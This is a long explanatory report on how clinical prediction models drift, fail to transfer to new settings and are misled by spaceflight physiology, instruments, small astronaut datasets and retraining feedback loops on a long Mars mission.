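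However, machine learning models do not always drift less than regression models. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, Davis (2017) found that one regression model for mortality drifted about as little as the random forest. That regression was fitted with a penalty that shrinks the influence of each predictor. A later study of hospital readmissions, summarised in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, found the opposite pattern. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which also combine decision trees, had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. Those errors are fairly mild. With a slope of 0.9 and no error in the intercept, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 12%.

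A more extreme case is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. It already overestimated risk in 2001, when it predicted an average risk of 5.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland and 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. The O/E ratio had halved, from 0.73 to 0.37, although the AUC showed no steady decline. Van Calster and colleagues, who describe these results from 317,292 operations, attribute the widening gap to two trends. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risk. Meanwhile, surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved, so surgeons could operate on people they might once have turned away. Guan and colleagues cite a study of UK heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 in which five machine-learning models also deteriorated.

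### Recent evidence, including models that held up

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large Russian healthcare organisation. Nobody changed their parameters or alert thresholds during the study. Kopanitsa compared each system's results before deployment with those from its first six months in use and from the period after that. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any change in discrimination was detectable. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patients.

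That last finding matters because software can count missing inputs immediately, whereas an outcome may take months to reach the record. But four anonymous systems in one organisation cannot show how common the pattern is. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained or whose thresholds they had changed. This made it easier to rule out updates as the cause of the drift, but it may have left out hospitals' most successful repairs.

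Calibration drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two hospitals. The models' AUCs did not vary significantly over the years. The researchers found signs of a calibration shift for delirium and sepsis, but it did not change the models' clinical usefulness, which they measured by weighing correct alarms against false ones at a range of thresholds. This can happen when the calibration errors move few patients across a threshold.

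A model can also do well on most measures and still predict too many or too few events in some years. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* describes a score that researchers froze in 2015 and applied to each new survey until 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, and the calibration slope was always within about 1% of ideal. But the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) went from 0.83 in 2017 to 0.92, then 1.02 in 2021, then 0.90. If researchers had scaled down all the risks to match the events in 2017, there would have been about 24% more events than predicted in 2021. The score used survey answers rather than hospital records, so it was not exposed to changes in clinical routines that might have affected a hospital model.

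There is much less evidence on how medical imaging models perform over time. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that their team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has put 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, and that few groups have published practical experience of monitoring such tools. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) tested breast cancer models that use shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a lump is. Some models still performed well after the scanner's software was updated, while others generalised poorly. An update may change the stiffness values the software reports for the same lump, and nothing in the model's input shows that the software caused the change.

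Medical models therefore do not always decay. One study found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but these came from several fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. CAN's performance before 2019 is among the best evidence that a locked model can remain accurate for years.

### A sepsis model that failed to transfer

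Epic, a US company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, also sells a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They used data from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported.

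At an alert threshold of 6 points, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the model could have helped in just 183 cases, where it identified sepsis in patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

These figures show that the developer's results did not hold in a new setting. They do not show that the model had drifted, because the researchers had data from only one ten-month window and no earlier results from the same hospitals. The model may have performed just as badly on its first day in Michigan. Part of the gap came from the two teams defining sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, while the researchers used clinical surveillance criteria and a combination of codes and signs of illness. In the University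 of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called the billing codes imprecise but accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four US health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and many alerts were false. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed that the result also depends on the evaluation method. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, but it fell to 0.62 when they judged every score separately, and only 4% of positive predictions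 were then correct. The second method is closer to what a crew would face, because the crew has to act on each score without knowing whether a higher one will follow.

Kolla and colleagues cite a study of 24 US hospitals that gives better evidence of change over time. In it, a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the pandemic, but some of the increase may have been appropriate because hospital patients were sicker.

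Applying a model to a new dataset can harm its calibration more than years of drift. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports on a model of severe tooth loss that was trained on a US health survey from 2016 and left unchanged. By 2024, its O/E ratio in the same survey had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, and its AUC from 0.864 to 0.850. In a different US survey, its AUC was 0.868 but its O/E ratio was 1.35, a larger calibration error than after eight years of drift, and in the opposite direction.

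The spread can be even wider for hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. It overestimated the risk on average, with an O/E ratio of 0.65, but the predicted ratio for a new group ranged from 0.23 to 1.89. Discrimination also gets worse. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) cites a review in which the AUC of radiology models commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when researchers tested them on outside data.

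### Two or three years with the same four people

A Mars mission would be shorter than most of these studies. One of the closest in length is a study of deaths in Maryland hospitals. Guan and colleagues report that four models in that study remained useful for more than a year after training and declined gradually over two and a half years.

The table applies some of the measured changes to a model that gives a crew member a 10% risk. The first two rows assume that the model is accurate at launch and that the O/E ratio then changes at the average pace found in the original study. All the rows assume that the error is proportional, so with an O/E ratio of 0.8, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 8%. The studies concern different diseases, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

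| Source of the error | O/E ratio | Real risk behind a predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth-loss model, 2.5 years of drift | 0.93 | 9.3% |
| EuroSCORE, 2.5 years of drift | 0.84 | 8.4% |
| CAN, step between the 2018 and 2019 scores | 0.80 | 8.0% |
| Tooth-loss model, moved to another survey | 1.35 | 13.5% |
| COVID-19 model, moved to a new group of patients | 0.23 to 1.89 | 2.3% to 18.9% |

At the crew's 8% threshold for starting the antibiotic, neither of the slow drifts would change the decision. The sudden change in the VHA data would put the patient exactly on the threshold, and using the model on a new patient population could put her well above or below it. If models behave in space as they do in hospitals, slow drift should concern a crew less than the model's error on the first day in space and any sudden changes after that.

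Some causes of hospital drift would hardly exist on the ship. EuroSCORE's predictions became inaccurate partly because surgeons began to accept different patients and treatment improved. A crew has no new patients and will mostly have to use the drugs and equipment it brought. Its members will age two or three years during the mission, which should matter little for most conditions compared with the gradual ageing of a hospital's patient population.

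But having the same patients throughout also makes a model's errors less likely to cancel out than in a hospital, where it sees many different patients. If the model overestimates one astronaut's risk because of something unusual about her body, it will probably do so every time she is ill, and only its errors for the three other crew members could offset this.

Routines also differ between hospitals and spacecraft. Vallée describes a hypothetical early-warning model that has learned from how often staff order laboratory tests. It fails in a second hospital where staff order them differently, although human physiology is the same in both. On a ship with one crew medical officer, such cues could disappear altogether, and the resulting transfer error would be present from launch. Later in the flight, a broken sensor or a test kit that has run out could lead to missing inputs, which Kopanitsa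 associated with poor calibration. A software update to the ultrasound machine could cause a sudden break, as it can on Earth.

The hospital studies also had far more patients, which made problems easier to detect. About 175,000 veterans had the event after the December 2019 scores, so Kolla and colleagues could measure the fall in the event rate very precisely. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 patients with the event and as many without it. A crew of four would fall far short of that for any serious illness, so they almost certainly couldn't tell from their medical records if the O/E ratio fell to 0.80 halfway to Mars. Meanwhile, weightlessness, radiation and confinement would be changing their bodies and the readings the model relies on.

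## How can spaceflight data mislead a clinical model?

Errors in a crew member's risk estimate can come from changes in the body during spaceflight, from the instrument that measures them, or from the model, which developers probably trained on other people. The bodily changes are the best documented, and several of them make a healthy astronaut resemble a sick patient on Earth.

### Healthy bodies that look ill

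In weightlessness, about two litres of fluid move from the lower body towards the head. *Spaceflight-associated neuro-ocular syndrome (SANS)* (Gew, Hyder and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting blocked nose, swollen face and widened jugular veins in the neck. On Earth, a blocked nose suggests a cold, and full neck veins can be a sign of heart failure. A model trained on hospital patients would have learned these associations, so it could overestimate the risk of both conditions in a healthy astronaut. Teaching it to ignore neck veins in space would also be risky, because doctors have found jugular vein clots in a very small number of crew members.

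Some astronauts also develop a group of changes to the eye and optic nerve during long flights, called spaceflight-associated neuro-ocular syndrome (SANS). Gew and colleagues report that 52 of 64 NASA astronauts (81%) had at least one sign of it. Of the 48 whose optic discs doctors could assess, 69% had swelling in the disc, which is where the nerve leaves the eye. On Earth, swollen discs are a warning of raised pressure inside the skull, but astronauts with swollen discs don't usually report the headaches or double vision that go with markedly raised pressure.

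Nobody has directly measured the pressure inside an astronaut's skull during a flight, so it is unclear what a model should infer from a swollen optic disc in space. A developer training a model to estimate skull pressure from eye scans would have no in-flight measurements to use as correct answers. Researchers estimated a rise of 6 mmHg from brain scans taken after landing, while others measured a fall of 4 mmHg in aircraft flights that produce about 20 seconds of weightlessness. Lumbar punctures done after landing, in some cases more than a year after the flight, gave pressures between 18 and 28.5 centimetres of water, on both sides of the 25-centimetre threshold for diagnosing one pressure disorder.

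Long flights can also shorten the eye and make the space in front of the lens shallower. *Artificial Intelligence for In-Flight Detection of Space-Related Ocular Trauma* (Zheng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that detects partly dislocated lenses in ultrasound images, with an AUC of 0.90. Because the model learned the lens's normal position from patients on Earth, it could mistake an astronaut's altered eye for an injured one, or miss a real injury. Nobody has reported a dislocated lens in space, so developers have no spaceflight cases to train the model on.

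Blood tests can also err in the other direction and make a loss look normal. *Six degrees head-down tilt bed rest caused low-grade hemolysis* reports that astronauts' total red cell mass fell by 10–15% after 9 to 14 days in space. A routine blood count measures concentration, which also depends on the volume of plasma, the liquid part of the blood. If an astronaut starts with 2 litres of red cells and 3 litres of plasma, red cells make up 40% of her blood. If she then loses 10% of each, she has 1.8 litres of cells and 2.7 litres of plasma, and the figure is still 40%. A model that used this figure to estimate how much blood she could safely lose after an injury would overestimate the amount.

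The concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, can even rise when plasma volume falls. In *Effects of Bed-Rest on Urea and Creatinine* (Bilancio, Lombardi and colleagues, 2014), 20 healthy young men spent 35 days in bed, a common way to imitate weightlessness on Earth. Their plasma volume fell by about 8%, and their haemoglobin rose from 146 to 155 grams per litre. After a real flight, the shortage of red cells can become visible. *Human Health during Space Travel* cites a study in which 48% of astronauts were anaemic when they returned from long missions.

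In space, the body destroys red cells faster than usual. Trudel, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Hemolysis contributes to anemia during long-duration space flight*, found raised levels of red cell breakdown products in 14 astronauts throughout six-month missions. *Understanding the complexities of space anaemia in extended space missions* gives the rate as about three million cells a second, compared with two million on Earth. On Earth, faster destruction can point to sickle cell disease or malaria, so a model without spaceflight data could suggest a diagnosis that is implausible for a screened crew.

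### A kidney estimate that depends on muscle

Kidney function shows how a change in one part of the body can distort a reading about another. Muscles produce creatinine, a waste product, and the kidneys filter it out. When production and removal balance,

creatinine level = production ÷ filtration rate

Suppose that before launch a crew member produces 1 milligram of creatinine a minute and his kidneys filter 100 millilitres of plasma a minute. His creatinine level is then 1.0 milligram per decilitre (100 millilitres). Software can estimate his filtration rate from his creatinine level, but the estimate depends on an assumed rate of creatinine production.

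If he loses enough muscle to cut production by 20% and his kidneys stay healthy, his creatinine level falls to 0.8. The software still uses his old production rate and estimates a filtration rate of 125, so his kidneys seem to have improved. If kidney disease then reduces his true filtration rate to 80, his creatinine returns to its prelaunch level of 1.0, and the software reports a normal rate of 100. The formulas used in hospitals are more complicated and also use age and sex, but they do not include muscle mass, as *Calf Circumference as an Indicator for Cystatin C Testing* explains.

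Muscle loss can also delay alarms. Doctors commonly diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches 1.5 times its baseline. With normal muscle, this crew member would reach that level when his filtration rate fell to 67. After losing muscle, he would not reach it until his rate fell to 53, if the software still used his preflight baseline.

The error can be large in hospital patients. *Top ten tips to manage patients after acute kidney injury* cites a study of critically ill patients that compared creatinine with cystatin C, which the kidneys also filter but whose level depends much less on muscle. At discharge, the creatinine formula gave a filtration rate of 92 and the cystatin C formula gave 68. But people in intensive care can lose about 2% of their muscle a day during the first week, far more than an astronaut who exercises does.

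The bed-rest study by Bilancio and colleagues suggests a much smaller effect. The men's muscle mass fell by about 3%, from 31.9 to 30.8 kilograms, which would inflate the estimate in the simple equation by less than 4%. Their blood creatinine fell, but the amount in their urine did not change, so their muscles were probably still producing as much as before. Cystatin C fell by 13%. Bilancio and colleagues concluded that the kidneys were filtering faster, so an estimate based on creatinine would have moved in the right direction.

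*The kidney, volume homeostasis and osmoregulation in space* reports that kidney filtration rose during the first days of one set of flights and then returned to its starting level. *Proteograph™-based proteome and sphingolipidome analyses identified novel serum biomarkers* notes that exercise and other countermeasures only partly prevent muscle loss on long flights. A model trained on Earth therefore needs to account for an early change in the kidneys and a possible later change in the muscles. The model's error on a flight to Mars would depend on how much muscle the crew kept.

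Measuring cystatin C on board might help, but it may not be a reliable substitute. In *Effect of prolonged standardized bed rest on cystatin C*, its level rose in women who stayed in bed, although they lost weight and the researchers had expected it to fall. The opposite result in the men could be due to sex, the length of bed rest or other differences between the studies. A model trained on only one of these groups could predict a change in the wrong direction for the other.

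### Instruments far from a laboratory

An instrument may give a different reading even if the crew member's body has not changed. *Point of care testing of biochemical markers for monitoring astronauts* (Ferraro, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) reviews small devices that test blood beside the patient. It describes current laboratory capabilities on the International Space Station as minimal and data on how such devices perform in space as limited.

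Small errors can build up over a long mission. If a reagent expires and the test begins to read 10% low, a true creatinine level of 1.5 would appear as 1.35, below the alarm threshold in the kidney example. A sensor that gradually loses sensitivity would produce a slow downward trend, which a model could mistake for muscle loss or better filtration. The crew could check whether the sensor was causing the trend by testing a sample with a known concentration, provided that the sample had not deteriorated too.

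Scan quality also depends on the person holding the equipment. On the space station, astronauts scan their own eyes while experts on the ground guide them in real time, as Cheung, De Louche and Komorowski (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence applications in space medicine*. A Mars crew would lose this live guidance because of the signal delay. Developers who trained a model on the station's scans would therefore probably be using better images than a Mars crew could take alone.

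Zheng and colleagues describe how eye images taken in flight could differ from those taken in clinics. Eye clinics use chin rests to keep the patient's head still, while a crew member with a handheld camera may produce a blurred or unevenly lit image. One model improved doctors' diagnoses of diseases at the front of the eye even when they used smartphone photographs, but its developers had tested it only on clear, well-lit pictures. A model could misclassify dust stuck to the eye as damage to the cornea. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding simulated dust, blur and cabin lighting to the training images, then checking how much accuracy the model loses.

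Radiation could also alter the stored model without affecting the reading. A charged particle can flip a bit in computer memory from 0 to 1 or back. If a model weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about one part in eight million, which would rarely affect a diagnosis. Flipping another bit doubles the weight to 1.0, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The last error would probably produce obviously wrong output, but the doubled weight might lead to answers that are slightly wrong but believable. How often such errors occurred would depend on the radiation, the shielding and whether the memory could correct its own errors.

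### The same test in a different population

A test can work exactly as it did on Earth and still mislead the crew if a disease is more common or rarer among them than on Earth. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of people without it (its specificity).

In a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill and the test detects 180 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 40 of the 800 healthy patients. A positive result is therefore right in 180 of 220 cases, or 82%. Among people as healthy as astronauts, the disease might affect only 1%. In every 1,000 such people, the test would detect 9 of the 10 who are ill but raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990, so only 15% of positive results would be right.

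SANS poses the opposite problem, because it affects most long-duration crews and has no exact equivalent on Earth. The table shows the same test at three levels of prevalence, including the 81% that Gew and colleagues report for any sign of SANS.

| People with the condition | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 82% | 97% |
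| 81% | 99% | 69% |

At 81%, a positive result adds little to what the flight surgeon already expected, and nearly a third of negative results are wrong. A crew that trusted a negative result could stop a treatment it still needed.

Prevalence also depends on how the disease is defined. Cheung and colleagues give a prevalence of 48% for SANS among long-duration astronauts, while a more recent figure is 81%. Part of the difference may come from detection, since the newer count includes swelling too slight to see without a scan. If the test in the example detected these mild cases equally well, which is unlikely, the share of negative results that are correct would fall from 91% to 69% under the newer definition. Disc swelling also becomes more common with longer exposure, so a probability that is right in the first month may be too low a year later.

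For other conditions, planners don't know the prevalence well enough to make a reliable correction. Cheung and colleagues cite an estimate of 90.49 infections among six people on a 950-day Mars mission. That is nearly six per person per year, many times the rate of upper respiratory symptoms recorded on the space station. The estimate covers more kinds of infection, but such a forecast can't be precise to two decimal places.

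Frequent testing for a rare disease can produce many false alarms. If four healthy crew members each took a test every day for 900 days, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 180 false alarms. Repeating each positive test could remove many of them if random noise caused the errors. Repetition would not help if an astronaut's eye had permanently changed shape, because the software would make the same mistake each time.

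### A few hundred people, most of them men

Training a model on astronauts is unlikely to solve these problems because there is so little data. Cheung and colleagues estimated that only around 600 people had ever travelled to space as of 2023, whereas a well-known model for detecting diabetic eye disease was trained on more than 128,000 images. Much of the astronaut data has also stayed confidential because readers could easily identify the patients.

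The available records can leave out the sickest people. After returning to gravity, some astronauts cannot maintain their blood pressure while standing. Cheung and colleagues report that researchers either do not test severely affected crew members or wait until they have recovered enough to take part. If six of ten astronauts had the condition and the three worst cases missed the test, the data would show three cases among seven people, or 43% instead of 60%. Some astronauts also hide symptoms of decompression sickness because they fear losing permission to fly. A model trained on these records would underestimate how common both conditions are.

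The records also describe some groups much better than others. *Will Virtual Doctors Care for Future Astronauts?* (Bimm and Cetorelli, 2021) reports that about 10% of people who had been to space by 2021 were women, and that every American who flew between 1961 and 1983 was a healthy white man over 30. Recent studies are still small and uneven. *Gene-environmental influence of space and microgravity on red blood cells* notes that only three of the 14 astronauts in the red-cell study by Trudel and colleagues were women.

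Bimm and Cetorelli argue that a model trained on such data would not detect problems equally well in everyone. They base this on the history of astronaut selection rather than on measured errors, but a calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose that 540 men and 60 women have flown, and that a condition affects 20% of the men and 40% of the women. A model that ignores sex would predict a 22% risk for everyone. Its overall O/E ratio would be 1, but the ratio would be 0.91 for men and 1.82 for women, meaning that the women's real risk would be nearly twice the prediction.

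Adding sex to the model would remove this bias, but the estimates would be less certain for women than for men. With one record per person, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for men and 12 for women. Splitting the women by age or ethnicity would leave only a few women in each group.

Astronaut data also include little serious disease, because space agencies select healthy people. The data can show how a healthy body adapts to weightlessness, but they contain few examples of how people with diabetes or heart disease would respond. Cheung and colleagues hope that space tourism will provide data on many more travellers. Tourists may be less healthy than professional astronauts, which would broaden the data, but short trips would reveal little about the second year of a flight.

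### Eye models and borrowed data

Developers have tried harder to build a clinical model from astronaut data for SANS than for any other condition. In *SANS-CNN*, Kamran, Hossain and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognise SANS in optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to show the layers at the back of the eye. They used transfer learning, which starts with a model already trained on other data. Their network had learned to recognise edges and textures from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They then added new final layers and trained the model with 6,303 eye scans.

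Each astronaut's scans went into only one of the training, validation and test groups. Otherwise, the model could have scored well by recognising an eye from its training data. On 945 test scans, the model's accuracy in detecting spaceflight-associated neuro-ocular syndrome (SANS) was 84.2%, with a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 85.6%. A version built on a different pretrained network detected 94.9% of SANS scans but wrongly flagged more than half of the normal ones.

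Two features of the data make these results hard to interpret. Experts labelled the scans over many years and may have applied different standards. The SANS scans were all taken during or after flight, while the normal group included scans from before launch. If flight scans looked different for a reason unrelated to SANS, such as blur, the model could have relied partly on that difference to classify them.

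There is also less independent evidence than the number of scans suggests. With 945 independent scans, the 95% margin of error around the accuracy would be about 2 percentage points. If the scans came from 20 people, and the model were right on all of a person's scans or wrong on all of them, the margin would be about 16 points. The real margin would lie between these two, since scans of the same eye are similar but not identical.

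Even a well-trained model could also mislead a crew that read its output as a probability without adjusting it. During training, Kamran and colleagues gave SANS scans more weight because there were fewer of them, so that scans with and without SANS counted equally. The model's output should therefore behave roughly as if half of all scans showed SANS. If 81% actually did, every scan's odds should be about 4.3 times higher. A scan that the model gave a 20% chance of showing SANS would then have a chance of about 52%, assuming that prevalence was the only difference.

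Huang, Jalili and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Deep Learning Models to Predict Spaceflight Associated Neuro-Ocular Syndrome*, attempted the harder task of predicting who would develop SANS from scans taken before launch. They trained one model on astronauts, one on bed-rest volunteers whose heads were tilted down, and one on both. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

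| Training data | Tested on astronauts | Tested on bed-rest volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts | 0.82 (0.54–1.0) | 0.67 (0.51–0.83) |
| Bed-rest volunteers | 0.76 (0.51–0.91) | 0.71 (0.50–0.91) |
| Both | 0.81 (0.53–0.95) | 0.72 (0.52–0.92) |

The model trained on bed-rest data did fairly well on astronauts, which is encouraging for transfer learning because researchers can recruit more volunteers for bed-rest studies than for spaceflight. But the intervals are so wide that each model could be almost perfect or little better than guessing. Adding bed-rest data to the astronaut data did not clearly improve the result.

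In the university's announcement, *New AI Tool Predicts Vision Loss Risk in Astronauts*, Lou and Bruch (2025) wrote that the model could predict SANS with up to "82 percent accuracy". But 0.82 was its AUC, which measures ranking rather than the share of correct predictions. They also explained that the team divided each scan into thousands of slices, which enlarged the training set without adding astronauts. The researchers cautioned that the models were not ready for clinical use.

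*Transfer learning as an AI-based solution to address limited datasets* (2023) proposes transfer learning for space medicine more generally. The method seems most useful for features that look alike on Earth and in space, such as the layers of the retina. It cannot establish how those features relate to an illness that behaves differently in space. Kamran and colleagues accept this limit, writing that SANS has no equivalent on Earth and that images from future flights will be essential.

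Tests in orbit have begun. Cheung and colleagues describe a European Space Agency project on the space station that connected a portable retinal camera to an iPad and gave the images to an AI model. But Zheng and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that nobody had validated an AI system for diagnosing eye conditions during spaceflight. Validation would require comparing a model's answers with reliable diagnoses in enough crew members.

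### Comparing astronauts with themselves

Astronauts have an advantage over most hospital patients because doctors can examine them repeatedly before launch. Zheng and colleagues recommend a preflight ultrasound of each astronaut's eyes, so that software can look for changes from that person's own anatomy. This would remove much of the error caused by comparing a woman with a mostly male population, or an unusual but healthy eye with an average one. For such measurements, a good personal baseline could be more useful than records from hundreds of other people.

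The software would still need to know which changes were larger than chance. Ferraro and colleagues recommend calculating reference change values from repeated measurements during the flight, instead of relying on fixed limits from Earth. The standard formula for the smallest meaningful difference between two results is

√2 × 1.96 × √(A² + B²)

where A is the instrument's random error and B is the person's normal variation, both as percentages. If each is 5%, a change has to exceed about 20% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the instrument's error doubles to 10% in space, the limit rises to about 31%. Personal baselines therefore work best with precise instruments, and the crew would need to measure that precision on board.

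A model also cannot determine from a baseline alone why a measurement changed. Weightlessness may shorten an astronaut's eye while an injury moves the lens, and both changes would appear as differences from the preflight scan. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how much normal variation to expect in flight. That information has to come from other astronauts, so the small population remains a problem.

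If an astronaut has flown before, her preflight baseline may already include the effects of an earlier mission. Gew and colleagues describe three astronauts whose eyes had not fully returned to their original shape up to 12 years after a flight, and Trudel and colleagues found changes in red cells a year after landing. Veterans' eyes may also respond differently from those of first-time flyers, but most studies have not separated the two groups. The existing data come mainly from stays of six to twelve months, and it is not known whether the changes level off or continue on longer stays.

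## Why can a model that keeps learning change in ways nobody intended?

An update can make a medical model worse even when the code works as intended, because the records it learns from partly reflect its own earlier advice and, on a ship, come from a few mostly healthy people. The evidence for this comes mainly from simulations on hospital records. In one of them, a model that kept learning ended up ranking patients less well than one that was never updated. Planners still have good reason to want software that learns during a long flight, since nobody knows how the crew's bodies will change, and MEDEA's learning module is one plan for this.

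### Successful treatment hides the risk

Suppose a model gives patients with certain readings a 20% risk of a serious infection. The alarm threshold is 15%, so the alarm sounds and the crew starts a treatment that halves the risk. Out of 100 such patients, 10 now develop the infection instead of 20. If the software retrains on these records without taking the treatment into account, it learns that the readings mean a 10% risk. The next patient with the same readings gets a score of 10% and the alarm stays silent. Nobody treats her, so her real risk is 20%. (A crew would see only one or two such cases, so chance would add to the error.)

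The retrained model's estimate of 10% is correct for patients who receive the treatment, but too low for those who don't. Later estimates depend on which cases the software keeps. If it retrains only on cases since the last update, the untreated patients push the estimate back to 20%, and the alarm switches on and off with alternate updates. If it pools all the cases from the flight, an estimate above 15% triggers treatment and one below 15% stops it, so the estimate settles near 15%, which is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

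In an early account of this problem, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to degrade. The same would happen with a locked model. In the example, the model predicts 20 infections and 10 occur, so its O/E ratio is 0.5, and an engineer who halved its predictions would stop it from raising useful alarms. Lenert and colleagues recommended including treatments in the model, but that would help only if some records show what happens without treatment. A crew that treats everyone above the threshold produces no such records, so the 20% figure would have to come from data collected before launch.

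Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how quickly retraining could do damage. They divided intensive-care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next. In the mildest case, they assumed that 5% of the model's correct warnings led to care that saved the patient, so they changed those patients' recorded outcomes from death to survival. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

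They set the alarm threshold so that the model always caught 90% of deaths. After one retraining, it raised false alarms for 73% of survivors (a specificity of 0.27), compared with 56% (0.44) for a model whose warnings had changed nothing. Its AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. The first retraining was worse than most, though. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48.

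Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that doctors who relied on the model neglected some patients, so that 1% of those it had correctly cleared died. If one patient in ten dies, this neglect adds about as many deaths as the successful warnings prevent. The added deaths are especially confusing to learn from because these patients looked healthy. However, Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect.

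The damage can spread from one model to another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers later trained a new model to predict death. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury became survivals in the new model's training data. The new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. This time the model overestimated risk, so treatment feedback does not always push predictions down.

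Two models can also interfere with each other on the same day. If a doctor acts on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction may no longer apply. When doctors in the simulation acted on 10% of correct warnings, fewer than 1% of predictions went out of date. When they acted on 75%, about a quarter of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions did. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment. A hospital might find this expensive, but a ship with one patient could probably do it easily.

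### Learning from its own diagnoses

Vaid and colleagues point out that models which diagnose a present illness avoid part of this problem, because treatment cannot change whether the patient was ill when the crew took the readings. But a diagnostic model needs someone to find out independently what was wrong. A hospital can send a sample to its laboratory or ask a specialist, but on a ship the only diagnosis in the record may be the one the software suggested and the crew accepted. *Advancing autonomy through lifelong learning* (Zhu, Bu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machines that learn continuously, lists dependence on costly and error-prone human labels as a continuing weakness even on Earth.

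The rare-disease test described earlier shows how large the error could be. It flags about 59 people in every 1,000, although only 10 have the disease. If the software stores all 59 as confirmed cases, it will estimate that the disease affects 5.9% of people instead of 1%. Adjusting its predictions to fit that rate would multiply everyone's predicted odds by about 6.2. A crew member with a real risk of 2% would then get a score of 11%, which is above the crew's 8% threshold for using a course of antibiotics. An O/E ratio calculated from the same records would look excellent, because the software would be checking its predictions against its own diagnoses.

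*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes how a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. A model predicts that a cancer patient will do badly, so doctors offer comfort care instead of treatment meant to cure, and the patient dies. The death then enters the record as a correct prediction.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they replaced the patient's real outcome with the model's prediction. The same substitution would happen on a ship if the software's diagnoses were stored as facts, even if nobody came to harm.

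Researchers started with a logistic regression that raised false alarms for 20% of survivors and updated it dozens of times. When the doctor always trusted the model, the false-alarm rate kept climbing. The AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in about the same order, but more survivors crossed the alarm threshold. After every update the researchers reset the threshold to bring the rate back to 20%, but some of the records they used already contained wrong outcomes. The updated model was also less well calibrated than the original.

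The damage depended heavily on how the model learned. False alarms rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of patients, and slowest when it also included the original training data. An earlier study of records from the same hospital had found that retraining on the past year alone was the best way to keep up with a change of software. Here it was among the worst methods, because a model that adapts quickly to real changes adapts just as quickly to its own mistakes.

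Adam and colleagues call their scenario a worst case. False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. This protection would be weaker on a ship, where the person judging the advice may not be a doctor. Challen and colleagues note that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions could apply to an astronaut caring for a sick crewmate.

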